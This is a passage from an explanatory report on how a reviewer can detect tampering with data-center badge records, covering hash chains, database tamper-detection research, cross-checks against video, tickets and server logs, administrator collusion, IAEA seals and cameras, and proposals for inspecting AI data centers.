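Comparing the database with a backup can reveal an edit only if the backup was made before the edit. If the host makes nightly backups at 01:00 and somebody deletes a 02:14 entry at 02:40, no nightly backup will contain the entry. The deletion might still leave a gap in the entry numbers, and the controller might still have the event.

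A large organisation may have another copy of its badge records that it doesn't think of as a backup. Johnson Controls says the enterprise version of C-CURE 9000 copies badge records, audit entries and cardholder data from each site to a master server. The help page *System variables for the Journal category* describes site servers sending badge records in blocks of 5,000 by default. An administrator who deletes an event at one site may therefore leave a copy on the master server. The reviewer should ask whether deletions carry over to that server and whether the site's administrators can log in to it.

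Backups need protection too, because an intruder can edit them, as the PremiSys case showed. Anyone who can write to the folder where OnGuard stores its archives may be able to edit the text files. The best backup for a reviewer is one that went to another company soon after the host made it and that the access control administrators could not have replaced.

### How hash chains work

All these comparisons depend on finding another copy. A hash chain instead makes later edits visible in the records themselves, provided that somebody outside the host has kept one short number. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

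hash of this entry = H(this entry, hash of the previous entry)

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It adds the card number, the time written as a plain number (02:14 becomes 214) and the previous hash, then multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Card number | Time | Hash | Hash if somebody changes the first card to 47190 |
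|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40718 | 02:14 | 524 | 828 |
| 2 | 51102 | 02:29 | 985 | 113 |
| 3 | 38855 | 02:52 | 644 | 540 |

For the first entry, 7 × (40718 + 214 + 0) = 286,524, and the last three digits, 524, are the hash. The second entry's hash, 985, is calculated using 524, and the third entry's hash is calculated using 985. Changing the card number in the first entry therefore changes all three hashes. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third hash was calculated using 985, not 524.

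Finding another entry with the same three-digit hash would be easy. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function, which typically produces 256 bits.

Deleting the third entry would not break the chain, because the first two would still link correctly. *Audit logs security*, a blog post by the security company Cossack Labs, lists removing entries from the end among the attacks a chained log has to resist. A reviewer who knows that there were three entries and that the last hash was 644 would notice the deletion.

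The host can also rebuild the whole chain. After changing the first card number, it calculates new hashes, 828, 113 and 540, and stores them in place of the old ones. The new chain is consistent, so it offers no protection against the host if the host has the only copy of the hashes. A reviewer who received the original final hash, 644, on the day it was calculated can detect the change because the chain now ends in 540.

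### Research on database tampering

In *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004) considered how to detect tampering in databases in general. They assumed that an insider could eventually gain full control of the database, its software and the computer it ran on. The insider could then recalculate any check value that depended only on the stored data, or replay all the transactions with false data.

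One way to detect tampering is to send hashes to an outside notary service. The database keeps every old version of a row and records when it was replaced. When something changes, the database calculates a hash of the new data and the time of the change, sends the hash to the notary and stores the receipt. An independent checker can later recalculate the hashes and check with the notary whether they match and when it received them. An insider who rebuilds the database can't backdate the notary's records to match.

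Contacting the notary about every row would be slow and expensive, so Snodgrass and colleagues combined all the rows changed in one transaction into a single hash. They built a version on an existing database engine and found that it added little work. The notary never sees the data, which could help a host that is not allowed to share names.

A mismatch shows that someone has tampered with the data, but not necessarily where. In *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, Pavlou and Snodgrass developed four methods for working out when the tampering happened and which data it affected. They suggest this might eventually help identify who did it. Even narrowing the tampering to one evening would help a reviewer greatly, because the next step is to find out who was logged in.

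Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described an earlier method for protecting log entries on a computer that an intruder might later take over. The intruder cannot read entries made before the break-in or alter them undetected. The computer shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it calculates a new key from the old one and destroys the old one. The intruder finds only the latest key and cannot work backwards to forge earlier entries. They can delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next communicates with the computer.

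This method works well against an outsider who breaks in on Friday and tries to change Thursday's records. It is weaker against a host that runs the computer from the beginning, because the host could copy the starting key before the computer destroys it. Snodgrass and colleagues similarly assume that the system works correctly until someone compromises it.

Some mainstream databases now have related features. SQL Server has included ledger tables since its 2022 version. They link changes through hashes and can produce a summary hash for storage elsewhere, and one type blocks updates and deletions. Oracle has a similar feature called blockchain tables. C-CURE runs on SQL Server, but its badge records are not necessarily in ledger tables, because the access control software has to support them and routine cleanup conflicts with a table that blocks deletions. The reviewer should ask the software's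 maker, as well as the host, whether the badge records are in ledger tables.

A host whose software has no such feature can still automatically export each day's events, calculate a hash and send it to the reviewer. If the hash goes out at midnight, an administrator has almost 22 hours to change an entry from 02:14 before anyone outside has a hash of it. Sending a hash every hour, on the hour, reduces that to 46 minutes.

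A matching hash proves only that an entry has not changed since the host sealed it, not that the entry was true, whatever schedule is used. If somebody enters on a cloned card in Marsh's name, the chain will preserve the entry under that name. A controller with altered software could also report an event that never happened, and the server would hash it along with the rest.

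## Checking badge records against other evidence

A false badge record can have a valid hash, so the reviewer also needs evidence from outside the access control system. An administrator who deletes Marsh's 02:14 entry to Hall 3 may be unable to delete the camera footage of Marsh at the door or the event a server logged when Marsh removed a drive, either of which could expose the deletion. Such evidence is most useful when the people who could have changed the badge records could not have changed it too.

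Some sources are less independent of the badge system than they look. Electronic locks on rack doors often report to the same access server as the hall door, so one administrator can edit both sets of records. Some timesheets take their hours from badge reads, so they will agree with the badge records even when those are false. For each source, the reviewer should ask where the data came from, who can edit it and which clock supplied the time.

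### Who controls each source

The table lists sources in order, from those the host's security staff usually control to those the reviewer owns. The retention periods are rough guides, so the reviewer should ask for the actual settings.

| Source | Who usually controls it | What it can confirm | How long it usually lasts | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door video | Host's security team | Who went in, and how many people | Weeks to months | Delete a clip, change the clock or turn the camera |
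| Rack-door locks | Host's security or facilities team | Which rack opened, and when | As long as badge records, if they share a server | Edit the log, or use a mechanical key |
| Maintenance tickets | Host's operations team | Why somebody needed to be there | Often years | Write or backdate a ticket |
| Staff rosters | Host's managers | Who was due at work | Often a year or more | Change the roster afterwards |
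| Vehicle gate | Host, landlord or guard company | When a vehicle arrived and left | Weeks to months | Use another person's car, or arrive on foot |
| Server events | Whoever runs the server, host or customer | When a machine opened or lost its connection | Until a small built-in log fills, or longer if copied elsewhere | Clear the log, or disable the sensor |
| Contractor invoices | Contractor | That a visit took place, and roughly when | Usually years, for tax reasons | Persuade the contractor to issue a false one |
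| Reviewer's seals and cameras | Reviewer | Whether anyone opened or moved something | As long as the reviewer chooses | Counterfeit the seal or block the camera |

The order can change from building to building. A customer that rents space for its own servers can send the servers' events to its own office, where the host can't edit them. In a cloud data center, the host normally runs the servers too, in which case their events are no more independent than the host's tickets.

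Video is the best of these sources for showing that the person at the door was not the cardholder, but it is often the first to be deleted. Digital Realty's policy is to keep footage for at least 90 days, or the legal maximum, which would be long enough for a monthly review but not for a yearly one.

Many servers have a switch under the lid that records when somebody opens the case. It won't detect somebody stealing a drive that slides out of the front, so the reviewer should also request events for missing drives, lost power and lost network connections. The network switch connected to the server normally also records a lost connection, which gives the reviewer a second record timed by a different clock.

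### Sixty replacements in one month

In an invented example, a reviewer compares Hall 3's badge records for June with the host's maintenance system, which lists 60 hardware replacements. Each entry gives the rack, the assigned technician and the time when the new part started working. The hall has badge readers for both entry and exit, so the reviewer can check whether the records place the technician inside at that time. They do for 57 of the 60 replacements.

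| Ticket | New part started working | Assigned technician | Badge records for the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 June, 10:05 | Okoro | In at 10:09, out at 10:41 |
| 33 | 17 June, 14:20 | Ruiz | None |
| 38 | 19 June, 03:10 | Lind | None |

The server's clock was 11 minutes slow, so Okoro seems to have finished the job four minutes before arriving. Okoro had to shut the server down to install a memory module. The server recorded losing its network connection at 10:01, but the network switch, which takes its time from the same source as the door controller, recorded the same loss at 10:12. With that correction, the new module started working at 10:16, while Okoro was inside. This comparison is better than measuring the server's clock in July because it gives the error on the day of the job.

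Ruiz works for the server's manufacturer and has no card. The visitor register shows Ruiz on site from 13:40 to 15:05 with Marsh as escort, and Marsh's card entered the hall at 13:52 and left at 14:48. The host wrote both records, so the reviewer asks the manufacturer for its own account of the visit. The manufacturer's account gives the same date and the serial number of the new part, and the door video shows two people going in, so the reviewer can close the query about this visit.

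In the third case, Lind was off duty on 19 June, and the badge records show nobody in the hall at 03:10. A supervisor thinks the night technician did the work and closed the ticket in Lind's name, but the records show no entry with the night technician's card either. The event numbers have no gap, but the controller has overwritten its copy of the records. The host deletes video after 30 days, and the reviewer asked for it on 24 July, 35 days after the job. Somebody may have followed a guard in, used a mechanical key or deleted a record. The reviewer should list these possibilities, note the missing footage and leave the case unresolved.

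If one theft a month were disguised as maintenance, 59 of 60 jobs would still have an explanation, so it would be a mistake to report on that basis that the records are 98% reliable.

The 57 matches are also weaker evidence than they appear. If a technician spends three hours of an eight-hour shift in the hall, the records have a 37.5% chance of showing them inside at any random moment of the shift, even if somebody else did the job. The reviewer could check video for a few of the matched jobs on the most sensitive racks.

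### Starting from the racks

A check that starts from maintenance tickets can miss an intruder, who has no reason to file one. The reviewer therefore starts from the rack doors and compares each opening with the badge records. The door locks recorded 140 openings in June, two of them when the badge records showed nobody in the hall.

One of the other two is rack 27 at 03:04 on 19 June. This is the rack on Lind's ticket, which makes it less likely that somebody typed the wrong time on the ticket. The second is rack 31 at 04:26 on 23 June, which has no ticket. The customer's server log shows a drive disconnecting at 04:27 and reconnecting at 04:39. The host had deleted the video one day before the reviewer asked for it.

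Comparing tickets with badge records could not have found the visit to rack 31. But starting from rack openings misses an intruder who works while somebody else is inside. If the hall has at least one recorded occupant for ten hours a day, an opening at a random time has a 42% chance of looking normal, and a careful intruder would choose one of those hours. Asking for a ticket or work order for every opening would help, though technicians also open racks just to check a cable or read a label.

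| What happened | From tickets to badge entries | From rack openings to badge entries |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes the badge entry for a genuine job | Finds it | Finds it only if the hall seems empty |
| An intruder with no badge record opens a rack at night | Misses it | Finds it if the hall seems empty |
| An intruder opens a rack while Marsh is inside | Misses it | Misses it |
| An intruder uses a copy of the technician's card during a planned job | Misses it | Misses it |
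| An intruder takes off a rack's side panel | Misses it | Misses it |
| The host invents both a job and the badge entry for it | Misses it | Misses it |

The reviewer could find the invented job by comparing the tickets with the rack openings, since a replacement with no matching opening may never have happened. The reviewer would probably need video to find the copied card.

### When the badge and video administrators collude

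Suppose the badge administrator let a friend into Hall 3 on 23 June and deleted the badge record, and the video administrator deleted the footage. Many cameras record only when something moves, so the gap left by a deleted clip can look the same as a period when the corridor was empty. A reviewer who counts the missing record and the missing footage as two confirmations that nobody came will become more confident in a false conclusion.

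Suppose the badge administrator and the video administrator each have a 10% chance of being dishonest. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are dishonest is 1%. If the two would only act together, the chance is 10%, and the video adds no protection. The same is true if one person runs both systems, which can easily happen because many access control products also manage cameras.

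In the June example, the rack opening at 04:26 would still expose the visit. But if the rack locks report to the access server, the badge administrator could delete that event too, leaving only the customer's server log.

The host can make collusion harder by giving the two administrators no rights on each other's systems. It can also send the reviewer a daily hash of the video and the rack log, as it might for badge records, so that the reviewer can detect later edits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, includes NIST's suggestion to rotate the people who jointly approve sensitive actions. If a different pair had to approve each deletion of video, the two administrators would need more accomplices.

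In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews because more accomplices mean more people who might talk. They warn that a violator could involve only a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance. Even if only two administrators were involved, guards and technicians may have noticed something, and the reviewer can interview them separately about the same night.

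None of this is enough if the host's management orders the deletion, because all the host's sources may then contain the same false account. The reviewer then has to rely on contractors, customers and equipment that the host does not control.

### How nuclear inspectors keep their own evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar problem at nuclear sites, where the operator or its government may be the one hiding something. It checks the operator's accounts of nuclear material and also uses its own seals and cameras. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reported more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras in use.

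A seal should make it obvious afterwards that someone has opened a container, though it does not stop them from opening it. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record before an inspector attaches it. The inspector later takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff check that the markings match. A newer IAEA seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has etched patterns that inspectors can check on site.

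An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. It records the date, time and duration of every opening. If somebody breaks into the seal's housing, the seal erases the secret keys used to prove its data are genuine. Fournier explains that the operator's staff may attach and detach these seals themselves, because inspectors can compare the recorded openings with the activities the operator declared.

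The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and the cameras encrypt and authenticate their pictures. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely removal route with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single trick or fault would defeat both. An independent body looks for weaknesses in every type of seal before the IAEA relies on it.

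DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that the IAEA is concerned that someone could bypass and repair a seal, or counterfeit one. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have built a prototype from materials that visibly "bruise" when someone tampers with them.

An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticised the IAEA for adopting, with very minor changes, seals designed for use inside the United States. Domestic equipment mostly protects an owner from thieves, but an inspector has to allow for the owner being dishonest and having plenty of time alone with the seal. A reviewer should also be wary of buying the host's usual brand of seal, since the host may have spares.

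### What transfers to a data hall

Single-use seals suit equipment that nobody should open between visits, such as a rack of switched-off machines or the cabinet that holds the Hall 3 controller. They would be impractical on working racks, where 60 replacements a month would mean attaching a new seal about twice a day. With an electronic seal, technicians could open and close the rack themselves, and the reviewer could compare the stored times with the tickets. An electronic seal would have recorded the 04:26 opening of rack 31 in a log that the host could not edit.

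The seal must also close the only way into the rack, but many server racks have side panels that come off easily. IAEA inspectors examine the container as well as the seal.

Camera surveillance is harder to transfer from nuclear sites to data centers. The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas with few activities that could look like a removal, and a data hall with 140 rack openings a month is much busier. It is still useful to follow the IAEA's rule that a camera should take at least two pictures during the fastest possible removal. If someone can open a rack and pull out a drive in 40 seconds, the camera has to take a picture every 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day. One of the IAEA's older cameras could hold up to 150,000 pictures, almost 35 days' worth at that rate.

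Stealing data also differs from stealing nuclear fuel because a thief can copy a drive and put it back. A seal would show that the rack was opened, but not whether anyone copied anything. If the thief copies the data over the network, neither the seal nor the camera will show it.

### Proposals for AI data centers

Recent proposals for checking AI data centers use many of the same tools, usually to confirm where AI chips are or what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. They also suggest that both sides monitor everything passing through the entrances. They think inspectors could start physical checks immediately, while the more technical methods need years of development.

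Baker and colleagues trust cameras less, classing them with financial audits among 15 supplementary methods that are either too limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. They were assessing methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI computing, which is harder than establishing who opened a rack. They also note that getting around a weak check can trigger a stronger one. For example, staff involved in forging financial documents could report it, which makes the forgery harder.

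The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would probably combine tamper-proof cameras, on-chip controls and on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites an auditing framework whose highest level, which its creators consider not yet feasible, includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception.

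The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two authorised people to be present in the most protected areas at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort who logs everything they do. If the badge records showed only one person inside, a reviewer would know that somebody had broken the rule or that a record was missing. However, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the facility, and the draft leaves open whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

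Another approach is to reduce the number of visits. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a special-purpose design with minimal staff on site and restrictions on what anyone can bring in. With two visits a month instead of 60 replacements, a reviewer could watch the video of every visit. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* acknowledges that restricted physical access is one of the constraints that make such buildings unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

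### Cost, confidentiality and consent

Nuclear inspection gives some idea of the labour involved. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two per location, so seals and cameras have to cover the months in between.

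Sending the pictures over the internet would save visits, and the IAEA does this at many sites. But doing so would conflict with the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, which bans wireless devices and outside network connections in the most protected areas. A reviewer at a site that follows the standard would have to collect the pictures in person.

A host may also object that a camera would reveal its security arrangements or other customers' equipment. The two sides can agree on a narrow field of view and encrypt the images. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting staff interviews to an agreed set of questions for the same reason. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's protective security agency, says customers should receive security details under a non-disclosure agreement when the contract goes out to tender. The tender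 stage would also be a good time to ask for seals and cameras, because the host is still trying to win the contract.

The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors need consent. Scher and Thiergart consider inspector access politically difficult even between governments that want an agreement. Under the nuclear agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the IAEA may attach its seals only "if so agreed".

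Consent to inspections can also end. Inspections in Iran stopped completely after attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. The head of the IAEA told Iran that an agreement on how to resume them was urgent because a new Iranian law might affect inspections (IAEA, 2025). The agency announced an agreement in September (IAEA, 2025).

A contract should therefore state what happens if the host removes a seal or switches off a camera. *An International Agreement* mentions a strict precedent from food safety, where US meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. A customer could similarly forbid work on its racks while the reviewer's camera is off, except in emergencies, which the host would have to report the same day.
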